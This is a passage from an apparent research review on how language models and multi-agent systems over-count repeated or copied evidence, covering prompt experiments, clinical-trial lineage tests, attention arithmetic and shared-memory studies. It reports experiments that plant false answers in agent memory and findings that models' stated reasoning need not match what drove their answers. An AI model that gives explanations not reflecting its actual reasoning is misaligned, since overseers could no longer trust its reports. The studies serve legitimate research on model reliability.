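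The main difference is that human participants usually had to rely on memory, even when they rated truth immediately after exposure, whereas the model did not. The lack of a delay matters less, since Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations in studies with immediate ratings, at least as large as the effect after a delay.

Griffin and colleagues think models might have a version of fluency. The activity inside the network presumably differs between a repeated sentence and a new one, and that difference could make the model more inclined to call the repeated sentence true. They also suggest that the model might be imitating its training text, in which people often accept statements they have heard many times. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only the ratings.

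A sentence is usually more predictable to a language model if it appeared earlier in the prompt. Researchers could begin testing the fluency explanation by treating predictability as a rough counterpart of ease. They would need to vary predictability without repeating the claim, as psychologists did with fonts, for example by putting the same claim in more and less common wording. If truth ratings followed predictability, and repetition had little further effect once predictability was held constant, the fluency explanation would have some support. If ratings didn't follow predictability, repetition would have to work in some other way.

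### Repetition in training data

Repetition can also affect a model during training. *CogBias* (2026) compares this with the illusory truth effect, citing earlier work in which models were highly confident of incorrect information that was common in their training data. Repetition in training is closer to the human case than repetition in a prompt in one respect, because the model no longer has the original text when it answers, only the changes that the text made to its parameters.

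Repetition is also one of the ways a model learns correct facts. During training, a sentence that occurs often has more influence on the parameters than one that occurs once. Many of those occurrences may come from writers who checked the fact independently, in which case frequency is a reasonable guide to truth. A model that confidently repeats a common myth may have learned it the same way it learned the capital of France. Griffin and colleagues considered training their model on the statements instead of putting them in the prompt, but rejected the idea because it seemed more like learning facts at school than like the usual experiment on illusory truth.

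The two kinds of repetition may also differ in how strongly they affect a model. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, copies did far more harm in the judge's prompt than in the learner's training data.

Experiments with prompts can separate the effect of repetition in the prompt from the effect of exposure in training fairly well, because the model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Bouleimen and colleagues mention as a limitation that their models may have seen similar statements in training. However, each statement was repeated in some conversations and new in others, so the model's earlier exposure to it was the same in both. That exposure could change the size of the effect, but it is unlikely to have produced the average difference by itself. Using invented statements would remove most of the remaining doubt.

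### What would justify the human name

The term "illusory truth effect" is accurate for a model only if the model rates a statement as truer after several appearances than after one, even though the later appearances added no evidence. The statements should be invented, and the model should read them without resharing them or playing a character. Its truth ratings would also have to rise more than its other ratings did from the same starting point. A model that passed this test would behave as people do, so the term would fairly describe its behaviour. Researchers would need evidence of something like fluency to claim that the cause is also the same.

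Some prompts in such an experiment should explain that the later appearances are automatic reposts of the first. If a model had been counting the reposts as separate reports and could use the explanation, the effect should disappear. If the text's familiarity was responsible, the effect might survive. The reprint notes in the study by Metales and colleagues come close to this test. Despite the note, phi4 kept accepting most of the false claims. This is consistent with a familiarity effect, but phi4 may also have ignored the note or failed to apply it. Llama 3.2 kept accepting them too, but familiarity is a poor explanation for this, because without the note it had responded to extra outlet names and not to repeated text.

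## Whether models that recognise a shared source act on it

When three articles repeat a claim from one press release, a model may count them as three pieces of evidence because it doesn't identify their shared source. It may also identify the source when asked but still count the articles separately when it judges the claim. Clearer labels on the articles might not help in the second case, because the model already has the information and doesn't use it.

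Researchers can tell these failures apart by asking about the origin in one conversation and about the claim in another.

### Several papers from one trial

Clinical trials are a good test case because one trial often produces several papers, such as a main report, a subgroup analysis and a longer follow-up. The later papers can add useful detail, but they describe the same patients, so a flaw in the trial affects every paper. People who review medical evidence therefore count each trial once, however many papers it produced.

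The preprint *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models do the same. In one case, the claim is that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent, and the model starts with evidence from the STRIVE trial. The researchers then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a different trial, ARISE.

In the recognition task, the model saw both additions and had to choose the one that was independent of the first trial. The aggregation task took place in a new conversation, where the model saw the starting evidence with one addition and judged the claim. It also had to flag whether the evidence contained independent corroboration. The researchers ran every prompt five times and ran the recognition task with the two additions in both orders.

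GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, chose the independent trial in all ten recognition runs for each of three drugs. But in all five aggregation runs for each drug, it flagged the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration. Qwen3-4B did the same for two of the drugs, and Ministral-3-8B for one. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B chose the independent trial only half the time, which is what a model would score by always picking the same position.

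GPT-5.5 handled other kinds of evidence well. Across nine cases, it treated exact repeats and empty updates as adding nothing in all 45 runs. It also ignored positive results from the wrong group of patients, and it registered a conflict when a new trial contradicted the claim. It made its mistake only with papers that came from the same trial but had different titles and contents.

However, the two tasks were not quite matched. The recognition prompt explained that a second paper from the same trial is not independent, but the aggregation prompt did not define independent corroboration, so GPT-5.5 may have taken it to mean agreement from another publication. A follow-up test on the kidney-disease drug supports this reading. Krishna and colleagues added a general statement to the aggregation prompt that reports from the same trial can add detail but not independent corroboration, and GPT-5.5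 no longer made the mistake in any of the five runs.

Qwen3-4B chose the independent trial every time in the recognition task, but it still flagged the second paper as independent after the prompt stated the rule. It did so again when the prompt stated that these two papers came from one trial. This is better evidence of a gap between recognising a shared source and acting on it, because the prompt gave the model both the fact and the rule.

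Two later cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, tested a prompt that told the model to group the papers by trial before judging the claim. The table shows the number of runs in which the model wrongly flagged a second paper as independent when it came from the same trial as the first. A dash means every answer broke the format rules.

| Model | HIV, ordinary prompt | HIV, grouping prompt | Lung cancer, ordinary prompt | Lung cancer, grouping prompt |
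|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Ministral-3-8B | – | – | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial in every run, so grouping did not make it discount all the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B's zeros for HIV treatment are harder to interpret because the model had failed the recognition task for that case and may have left the flag off for an unrelated reason.

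The experiments contain fewer independent observations than runs. GPT-5.5 made the mistake in 15 runs of the original cases, but those runs repeat three examples. The four smaller models always chose the most likely next token, so their five runs of a prompt would normally give the same answer and count as one observation.

The flag is also a yes-or-no label, so the main result doesn't measure how much extra weight the second paper received. A model could mislabel that paper and hardly change its confidence in the claim. Krishna and colleagues sensibly avoided using the models' numerical support scores as the main measure, because a second paper can legitimately strengthen a claim by adding detail.

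### Following a record through its messengers

Zhang and colleagues directly measured the effect on the model's choice, using a much larger set of 500 invented scenarios. In one, the model must choose which of two cabinets holds a reference binder. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00, and messengers pass on later observations.

To test recognition, the researchers asked the models which original record each message came from. To test whether the models acted on that knowledge, they compared prompts that changed one step at a time. They started with a single report, repeated it, gave the repeat to a second speaker, and then replaced the second speaker's record with a separate one. The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The first column of figures shows the share of origin questions each model answered correctly. The others show how much each step changed,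 in percentage points, the share of scenarios in which the model chose a particular option of the two.

| Model | Origins identified | Report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Separate record instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
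| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.8% | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

A messenger who faithfully passes on a record adds no evidence, so the correct value in the two middle columns is zero. GPT-5.4 came close to zero and responded strongly to a separate record, so it both recognised the shared origin and acted on it. Claude Opus 4.7 also identified nearly all the origins, but repeating the report and adding a second speaker together moved its choices by 27 points. Replacing the shared record with a separate one moved them by another 27 points, so a second speaker with nothing new to report had about half the effect of one with a separate observation.

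GPT-6 Sol made a different error. Repeating a report moved its choices by 23 points, in the opposite direction to the one in which a separate record moved them. It isn't clear why, but a repeat should not have moved them at all.

The same model can take a shared origin into account in one setting and ignore it in another. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied whether the reports came from separate records, how clearly the evidence identified its subject, and how often the sources had been right before. GPT-6 Sol's choices now depended almost entirely on the sources' past accuracy (an effect of 94.3 points) and barely on whether the records were separate (0.7 points). GPT-5.4 showed the reverse pattern, with effects of 10.9 points for past accuracy and 70.2 for separate records. A model that discounts copies in a simple prompt may therefore stop doing so when the prompt contains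 another reason to prefer one side.

The clearest gap between recognition and use in this benchmark concerns past accuracy rather than shared origins. In another test, one source had been right seven times out of eight and a rival four times out of eight, and the researchers then swapped the two records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more accurate source 99.5% of the time, but the swap did not change its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the more accurate source every time, and the swap reversed its choice in every scenario. Failed recognition can't explain the weak responses, because the swap changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 0.7 points even in scenarios where it had identified the more accurate source in both versions.

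These forced choices may hide some of a model's response. The open-weight models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' settings, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

### Restating the origins and adding a rule

Restating the relevant facts just before the question might help a model that has them but doesn't use them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios. Each model received the original prompt, or the same prompt with one of four additions. The first was a sham of similar length with no relevant content. The second restated the facts about sources, records and times in prose. The third was a ledger that organised the same facts by source and record. The fourth was the ledger plus a rule on what to consider when evidence conflicts, including that repeated reports of the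 same evidence are not independent corroboration.

The table shows how many points the models' choices moved when a second speaker's record was separate instead of shared.

| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 59.4 | 28.6 |
| Sham | 30.0 | 65.6 | 42.6 |
| Restatement | 14.4 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Ledger | 36.2 | 54.2 | 25.4 |
| Ledger and rule | 58.2 | 73.4 | 44.8 |

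Restating the facts made all three models less sensitive to whether the records were separate or shared an origin, probably because the restatement covered several kinds of facts and the models gave more weight to some of the others. In the two larger models, sensitivity to the sources' past accuracy rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. Sensitivity to the time of the reported events rose in all three.

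The rule added about 20 points in each model compared with the ledger, but results with the sham text showed that any extra material can change the result. Compared with the sham, the rule added 28.2 points in Qwen3.5-9B, 7.8 in Qwen3.5-27B and only 2.2 in Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers also had not chosen lineage in advance as one of their main outcomes.

A model could become more sensitive to separate records by giving them more weight or by giving repeats less. The earlier steps in the series add up to how much further two speakers with one record moved each model than a single report did. With the original prompt, the difference was 5.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 7.8 for Qwen3.5-27B and 18.8 for Qwen3.6-27B. With the rule, it was −0.2, −3.6 and 15.8, respectively. The rule brought the weight of a repeated record close to zero in the first two models, but most of it remained in Qwen3.6-27B.

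### Asking a model which document mattered

A user could try to detect double counting by asking a model which documents its answer depended on. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, using 200 of the yes-or-no questions in GroupQA, which have about nine documents each. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "Yes". The model named the right document for 26% of the questions.

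That is better than guessing, which would succeed about 11% of the time with nine documents, but too unreliable for checking an answer. The test may be slightly unfair to the model, because all the documents together changed its probability of "Yes" by less than one percentage point on average. With effects this small, several documents may be almost tied for the largest.

Removing one document at a time is also a poor way to detect double counting. Suppose three articles based on the battery press release together determine a model's answer. Removing any one may change the answer very little because the other two remain, so each article looks unimportant. A better test would remove all the articles from one origin at once.

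### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Models can also fail to act on their own judgement that an answer is wrong. In the preprint *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis gave models three separate tasks with the same problem: solve it unaided, judge whether a proposed answer was valid, and solve it again after a user or tool had proposed that answer.

Some of the problems were logic puzzles in which the model had to mark each of several statements true or false without breaking any of a list of rules. A proposed solution is easy to check because one broken rule makes it invalid. Twelve models with 3 to 70 billion parameters adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid solutions that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. One model rejected every invalid solution and then adopted them all. The rate reached 99.4% in some tasks about physical systems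 and DNA sequences. Correct rejection made the most difference to a model's later answer on problems where checking was easiest.

Kawada and Kellis also looked for the cause inside the networks. A transformer passes information through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers representing the model's current state. The researchers altered these states and checked whether the answer changed. A proposed answer began to determine the final answer about 79% of the way through the layers in a Llama model and 81% in a Qwen model.

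The researchers then found a direction in the internal states of both Llama and Gemma that distinguished valid proposed answers from invalid ones. Pushing the state along that direction changed Gemma's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's. Llama's internal state therefore encoded whether a proposal was valid, but this information did not control its answer. A further analysis separated the part of the state that the model could put into words from the part that determined whether it adopted a proposal. In both Llama and Qwen, the first part contained none of the second.

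They also found that when they changed a model's answer by intervening on the model's internals, its stated verdict could change to match. So a model's explanation that it discounted the copies is weak evidence that it did.

These experiments show that a network can represent a fact relevant to its decision without that fact affecting the decision. The same explanation is therefore plausible for Qwen3-4B's behaviour with clinical trials. But the experiments concern wrong answers rather than shared origins, so they don't show that a model stores or ignores knowledge of a shared origin in the same way. The contrast between Gemma and Llama also suggests that the answer would depend on the model.

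Models respond to statements about where an answer came from. In arithmetic problems, all nine models tested adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote that they believed it. The median difference was 17.6 percentage points. But the models had no way to confirm that anyone had used a calculator, so they were responding to the user's claim about the source.

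### How copies could gain weight inside a network

None of this explains why copies would gain weight in the first place. One possible reason is the arithmetic behind a transformer's attention weights. An attention head, one of the many units that set these weights, gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If we treat each passage as a single token, the weight of passage i is

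weight of i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where s is the score and n is the number of passages. If k copies each have score s and one rival passage has score t, the copies together receive

k × exp(s) / (k × exp(s) + exp(t))

When the scores are equal, k copies against one rival receive k / (k + 1) of the attention. Two copies receive two thirds, three receive three quarters, and ten receive 91%. In the battery case, a head that gave all four articles equal scores would get three quarters of its information from the press release and one quarter from the consumer magazine's test.

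To cancel this advantage, the head would have to lower the score of each of the k copies by log k, or 1.10 for three copies. The formula doesn't do this automatically, because the head scores each passage separately. A trained network could still learn to do it, since the second copy's internal representation can carry information about the first.

This calculation is an illustration for one attention head. A real passage has many tokens, and a model has many heads in each layer. The share of attention is also not the probability of an answer, so a head that takes three quarters of its information from one side doesn't make the model 75% confident in that side.

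The arithmetic fits the finding that the first few copies matter most, and Hu and colleagues used a fuller version of it to prove that the effect must level off. But Metales and colleagues found that copies from one outlet had no effect on Llama 3.2, while the same copies under three outlet names did, and the arithmetic doesn't explain this difference. It also can't fully explain the results for models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which gave copies almost no weight. Attention may give copies an initial advantage that the rest of the network can strengthen or remove.

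Models may also have learned to copy. Text often repeats itself. For example, a name that appears once in an article usually appears again. A model trained to predict the next token therefore benefits from finding an earlier passage like the current one and predicting that the same words will follow. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. If the prompt states three times that the battery keeps 90% of its capacity, these heads would have three places to copy "90%" from when the model begins to write about capacity.

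Exact copies should benefit most from this process, because rewording breaks the match between passages. The evidence for this is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more false claims after three differently worded reports than after three identical ones, which copying alone would not explain. Copying more plausibly explains the results of experiments in which one detail, such as a date of birth, appears unchanged in two identical tables.

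A third possibility is that models learned to treat agreement as a sign of truth. In much of the text they train on, a claim that several writers repeat is more likely to be true than one that a single writer makes, and a summary of several articles usually follows the majority. A model could learn to treat the passages in its prompt the same way, which would mislead it when the prompt reveals that the sources are copies. This habit could explain why outlet names and rewording sometimes increase a copy's effect, because both make the reports look more like agreement between independent sources.

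All three explanations are still conjecture for repeated evidence. The proof about attention shows what must happen under its assumptions as copies accumulate, but not how much of the effect of two or three copies comes from attention. Naphade, Krishna and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did not examine the inside of any model. Kawada and Kellis did, but they traced how a proposed answer influences the model, and their intervention did not target a shared origin.

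An experiment on an open-weight model could test the attention explanation directly. The model would read three copies of one passage and a single rival passage as usual. Researchers would then subtract log 3 from the copies' attention scores wherever the question and answer tokens attend to them. The three copies would together receive about as much attention as one, but their internal representations would stay the same, including any trace of the repetition.

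If the copies lost their extra influence on the answer, their share of attention would be the main cause of that influence. If they kept it, repetition must affect the model in some other way, perhaps because the model has learned to give more weight to claims that sources agree on. Researchers could test this explanation by training small models on artificial text in which repeated claims are no more likely to be true than others, and comparing them with models trained on text in which repeated claims are more likely to be true.

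A second intervention would test whether the model uses a shared origin that it has recognised. The researchers would give the model the same three articles twice, once with a note that they come from a single press release and once with a note that they report separate tests. They would then transfer the internal state that represents the shared origin from the first run into the second. If the model's confidence fell to the level that one report justifies, this would show that the state controls the answer. If the model described the articles as copies but its confidence stayed the same, it would be recognising the shared source without acting on it.

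## What happens when many agents cite one memory entry

Agents that work together often share a memory that they can all search and add to. If several of them restate the same note and save their versions, the memory can soon appear to show many sources agreeing.

### One note and ten records

Suppose an agent reads the manufacturer's press release and stores a note in shared memory that the battery keeps at least 85% of its capacity after 2,000 charges. Beforehand, the claim was as likely to be true as false, and the note is right with probability 0.65. Nine other agents working on related tasks each search the memory, use the claim in a summary and store that summary. None of them tests a battery, and each would have repeated the note whether or not it was true. An eleventh agent then searches for the battery's capacity and finds ten records that agree.

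The correct probability is still 0.65. If the eleventh agent treats the records as independent, it multiplies the even odds by 1.857 ten times and gets odds of about 488 to 1, or a probability of 0.998. It would then expect such claims to be false about once in 490 cases, when they would actually be false in 35% of cases.

The nine agents can make the same mistake. The third agent to handle the claim finds two records and would put the probability at 0.775 if it counted both. The sixth finds five and would put it at 0.957 if it counted them all. If these agents then call the claim well established in their summaries, the last reader finds stronger wording as well as more records.

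Double counting also makes the error harder to correct. Suppose a laboratory whose tests are right 95% of the time reports that the battery fails. This divides the odds that the battery lasts by 19, so the probability should fall from 0.65 to 0.09. For the agent that counted ten reports, it falls only from 0.998 to 0.963. The laboratory would have to be right 99.8% of the time to lower that agent's probability to 0.5.

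Bara calls a report like one of the nine summaries an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network creates many identities to gain influence. Epistemic Sybils also make a claim look better supported than it is, but nobody has to intend it. Bara uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that reports produced from one piece of evidence alone can't together contain more information about the claim than that evidence does. A later report can still add a detail from the evidence that the first left out.

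Having all ten agents check the press release would probably help only a little if they run on the same model, because they would tend to misread it in the same way, as the model in Bara's experiment with revenue memos did. Bara did not test chains of agents that pass a report along, like the one in the battery example.

### Persuasion bias in a small network

Economists have studied a similar process among people. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled people who talk repeatedly and don't allow for repetition in what they hear. In each round, everyone averages the opinions of the people they listen to as if those opinions were new information. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

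A network of three agents shows why. The central agent hears both outer agents, but they hear only the central one. Each agent averages its own estimate with those it hears, giving them all equal weight. Suppose the central agent first estimates that the battery keeps 90% of its capacity, and the outer agents both estimate 70%. If the three estimates are equally reliable and independent, the best answer is their mean, 76.7%.

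| Round | Centre | Each outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Final opinion | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The centre has the best answer after one round, because by then it has received every estimate once. In the second round it moves away from that answer by averaging in the outer agents' new opinion of 80%, which gives half its weight to the centre's own earlier estimate of 90%.

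To find each agent's influence, multiply the centre's opinion by 3 and each outer agent's by 2, and add the results. The total stays the same from one round to the next. Once all three agents hold the same opinion, the total is seven times that opinion, so

final opinion = (3 × centre + 2 × first outer agent + 2 × second outer agent) / 7

where the values on the right are the starting estimates. The centre supplies 3/7 of the final opinion, or 43%, instead of the third it deserves.

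The distortion is greater in larger networks of this shape. With nine outer agents, the centre supplies 10/28 of the final opinion, or 36%, instead of an equal share of 10%. The group's opinion is only as precise as the mean of 5.8 independent estimates, although the agents started with ten. However many outer agents join, the group's opinion is never more precise than the mean of nine independent estimates.

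A memory entry is like the centre in that every agent reads it, and later entries can return its content to agents that have already used it. But the centre listens to the others and changes its opinion, whereas an entry stays the same until someone edits it. If an agent started at 70% and repeatedly reread an entry that gives 90%, averaging it in each time, its opinion would move to 80%, 85%, 87.5% and so on, approaching 90%. The entry would then determine almost the whole opinion rather than 3/7 of it.

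The network also has a fixed number of agents, whereas write-back keeps adding records. The calculation tracks the agents' opinions but not their confidence. In the ten-record example, all the records already agree, so averaging them changes nothing, and the only error is in how confident the agents are. Language models also don't average with fixed weights. Each further copy tends to have less effect, and some models ignore copies when given the records' origins.

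### How an agent's own notes crowd out a correction

In their October 2026 preprint, *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues followed one note through the memory of a single agent. They took 190 questions from four existing benchmarks and planted a wrong answer to each in the agent's memory. The wrong answers were real answers to other questions, so some were obviously out of place. For example, the planted answer to a question about where a woman had moved from was "abstract art", when the correct answer is Sweden.

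The researchers tested each question with three versions of the agent's history. In the first, the agent stored the note once. In the second, it also retrieved the note six times without writing anything. In the third, each of the six retrievals added a new record derived from the note. The researchers then added the correct answer as a verified correction, ran 30 more searches that wrote nothing, and asked the question.

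They measured how much of the search results the old note and its descendants occupied:

occupancy = (w₁b₁s₁ + w₂b₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

For each record, b is 1 if it descends from the old note and 0 otherwise, and s is the record's similarity to the note. The weight w is 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is the record's rank, so the top result counts most. A single descendant at the top of four results gives an occupancy of about 0.39.

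The table compares the read-only and write-back histories in four memory systems. Occupancy was measured before the correction, and the model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the answers at the end.

| Memory system | Occupancy, read-only | Occupancy, write-back | Correct answers, read-only | Correct answers, write-back | Old answer repeated, write-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 0.390 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 68.4% | 19.5% |
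| Mem0 | 0.402 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 66.3% | 21.1% |
| Chain-of-Memory | 0.390 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 64.2% | 23.2% |
| LangMem | 0.390 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 67.4% | 21.1% |

Reading the note six times had no effect. Occupancy was the same as when the agent had stored the note once, and the model never repeated the old answer at the end. Writing back to memory filled nearly all the search results with versions of one note and reduced the number of correct answers by about a third.

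The correction reduced occupancy only to between 0.70 and 0.72, and after 30 more searches it was still between 0.65 and 0.67. This is unsurprising, because the searches didn't add or delete anything, and they didn't represent any particular length of time. But it shows that the problem doesn't go away by itself in a store that keeps everything.

The four systems also provide weaker confirmation than they seem to. A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem had identical occupancy, to three decimal places, in all 30 later searches. They evidently ranked these records the same way, so they count as a single test on this measure.

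The model may have counted the repeated notes as extra evidence, or it may never have seen the correction. The searches returned only four or five records, so the old note's six descendants could fill the results and crowd out the correction. After the correction was added, the search found it for about 80% of the questions in three of the systems and for 69% in Chain-of-Memory. A-MEM's search missed the correction for 20.3% of questions, and the model repeated the old answer for 19.5%. These may be largely the same questions. If so, the model gave the old answer because it had no other, and double counting played little part. Nearly 32% of A-MEM's answers were wrong, so at least some errors must have come from questions where the search did find the correction, but not all of the wrong answers repeated the old note.

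The experiment therefore shows that copies can do harm by taking up space in the results, even if the model correctly weighs everything it reads. To test separately whether the model treats copies as extra evidence, the researchers would have to keep the correction in the results and vary only the number of old records beside it.

### Correcting the record when the agent searches

Li, Yao and colleagues propose a three-stage remedy that runs between the search and the answer, without changing the stored notes. The first stage groups records by the source they descend from and keeps one from each group. The second removes records that a verified correction has replaced. The third gives the model the verified evidence, tells it to prefer that evidence, and checks the draft answer against it.

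The remedy raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The starting figures are higher than in the table above because they average the read-only and write-back histories. The researchers also tested the parts of the remedy separately with DeepSeek.

| What the remedy included | Correct answers | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 10.6% |
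| One record per source | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Removal of replaced records | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, with the verified evidence | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| All of these, with the final check | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Keeping one record per source corrects the count, but this alone lowered accuracy by 17 points and barely reduced the use of the old answer. The filter could keep the wrong record or discard useful context. Removing records that had been replaced nearly eliminated the old answer but did not supply a new one. Accuracy improved only when the model also received the verified answer, so most of the benefit came from identifying the right record and showing it to the model.

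The benchmark provided that knowledge by labelling every record with its source and marking the corrections as verified. When the corrections were missing or unreliable, the remedy reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it withheld old notes with nothing to replace them. Errors in the source labels did much less damage. The remedy also raised accuracy in shopping tasks (61% to 87%) and medical questions (58.5% to 85%), but reduced it in travel planning (78.5% to 69%). The model had never repeated an outdated answer in the travel tasks, so the remedy could only remove information the model needed.

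Some of this should carry over to memory that many agents share. A search engine ranks a restatement the same way whoever wrote it, and it still returns a limited number of results. Several agents can also produce six restatements much faster than one can. But the write-backs in the experiment appear to follow a template that repeats the full question and the old answer, so they match later searches unusually well. Real agents would use different words, omit details or disagree, and a shared store may have rules about what they can add.

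### What a shared memory lets in

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on teams of six agents. In each of six rounds, the agents read their assigned sources, searched the shared memory and proposed claims. An admission rule then determined which claims were stored. At the end, a separate reader answered a question using only the memory. All the facts were invented, and the agents and reader in each team came from the same model family. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5, each in 100 configurations of the experiment.

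When the memory held one false claim and nothing true on the subject, the readers repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. They could decline to answer, and did in all 1,551 cases where the team had stored nothing. Repeating the only available claim may be reasonable, since a claim that is right with probability 0.65 is still the best guess. The experiment recorded the readers' answers but not their confidence.

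A single false entry was therefore enough to mislead readers, and more could hardly make things worse. Readers gave the false answer 95% of the time with two false entries and 89% of the time with three or more. Repetition may matter more when the memory also contains a true entry. In those cases, readers gave only the false answer 15% of the time with one false entry and 42% of the time with three or more. Double counting would produce this pattern, but the 42% comes from only 24 cases, and readers never gave only the false answer in the eight cases with two false entries.

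Teams differed greatly in how many false entries they stored from one false claim. In ten configurations, an agent received a false claim and a reworded copy of it, and the memory accepted every entry. Across all ten, the Qwen and Claude teams each stored 9 false entries, the Gemma team stored 10, and the Llama team stored 182, or about 18 for each false claim. Yet over all 100 configurations, the Llama reader gave false answers only slightly more often than the Qwen reader (47% against 45%). The extra entries changed few answers because a single entry would usually have had the same effect.

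#### Rewording and source labels

The researchers used the two-source configurations to test which admission rules let copies through. The table shows how often the reader gave the false answer, averaged over the model families.

| Admission rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
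| Language model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two sources, after merging near-duplicates | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Full knowledge of origins | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The majority vote let most copies through in any form, because a claim needed only one supporting source and no visible contradiction. The rule that required two sources stopped every exact copy but missed most reworded ones, which fell below its threshold for similarity. A stricter check that compared meaning rather than wording did better, with false answers in 10% and 15% of the two reworded cases. (It ran with only two of the four model families, as did the rule with full knowledge of origins.)

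Bara found the same weakness in a different setting. He gave a duplicate check four reports at a time, drawn from either one memo or four separate memos, and attached explanations that used either similar or different vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary changed the number of groups the check found by 1.43 on average, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. At every similarity threshold, the check either separated at least 85% of the pairs that shared a memo or merged at least 85% of the pairs that didn't. Bara wrote the explanations to stress the check, so ordinary rewording would probably mislead it less often.

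The rule with full knowledge of origins still stored a false claim 95% of the time when an independent source also supported it. An agent that knows the origins can count the sources, but those sources can still be wrong.

The source-type gate instead admits recent claims that an authoritative type of source supports and no other source contradicts, regardless of the number of reports. Across all configurations, it reduced false answers to between 6% and 9%, compared with 32% to 47% when the memory admitted everything. Correct answers also fell, slightly for Qwen (from 65% to 63%) and much more for Gemma (from 77% to 58%).

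The trade-off is sharper than those averages show. In two kinds of scenario, the gate led to correct answers 90% of the time. In a third, where a later report depended on an earlier background fact, it led to no correct answers, apparently because the sources lacked an authoritative label. The gate also depends on labels being accurate. When the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official document, 70% of readers gave the false answer.

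Rules that count sources prevented more correct answers. The rule that required two sources cut false answers to between 11% and 18%, but readers gave the correct answer only 17% of the time, because most true claims had a single source. Merging duplicates instead of rejecting them avoided this problem but did little to reduce false answers. Mem0, one of the systems in the Memory Echo study, merged 67% of the entries that the Gemma team added, but Gemma's rate of false answers stayed at 32%. Mem0 mostly merged new false entries into existing false entries, so the reader could still find a false one.

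#### Switching off the loop

Li, Wang and colleagues also measured the write-back loop directly. They admitted every claim to the shared memory and stopped the agents from reading it, but still let the final reader use it.

| | Claude Opus 5, agents read the memory | Claude Opus 5, agents don't | Qwen3.5-9B, agents read the memory | Qwen3.5-9B, agents don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
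| False entries stored, in 60 configurations | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False answers at the end | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

About three quarters of the Claude team's claims disappeared when the agents could no longer read each other's entries, so most of its claims had followed from earlier entries rather than from the agents' own sources. The number of false entries hardly changed, because the falsehoods came from the agents' assigned sources. Reading the memory led the Claude agents to write many more claims, but very few of these were false.

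This is evidence against the simplest version of the ten-record story, at least for these two models. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not repeat the test with Llama, whose agents restated false claims far more often. They also admitted every claim to the memory, so agreement did not affect what entered it. The extra agreement might help a false claim get in under a rule that counts supporters, but nobody has tested that.

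### When other agents argue for a false memory

Agents can also adopt a false claim in conversation and then store it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An et al., ICLR 2026) studied this as a version of the Mandela effect, named after a false memory many people share, that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

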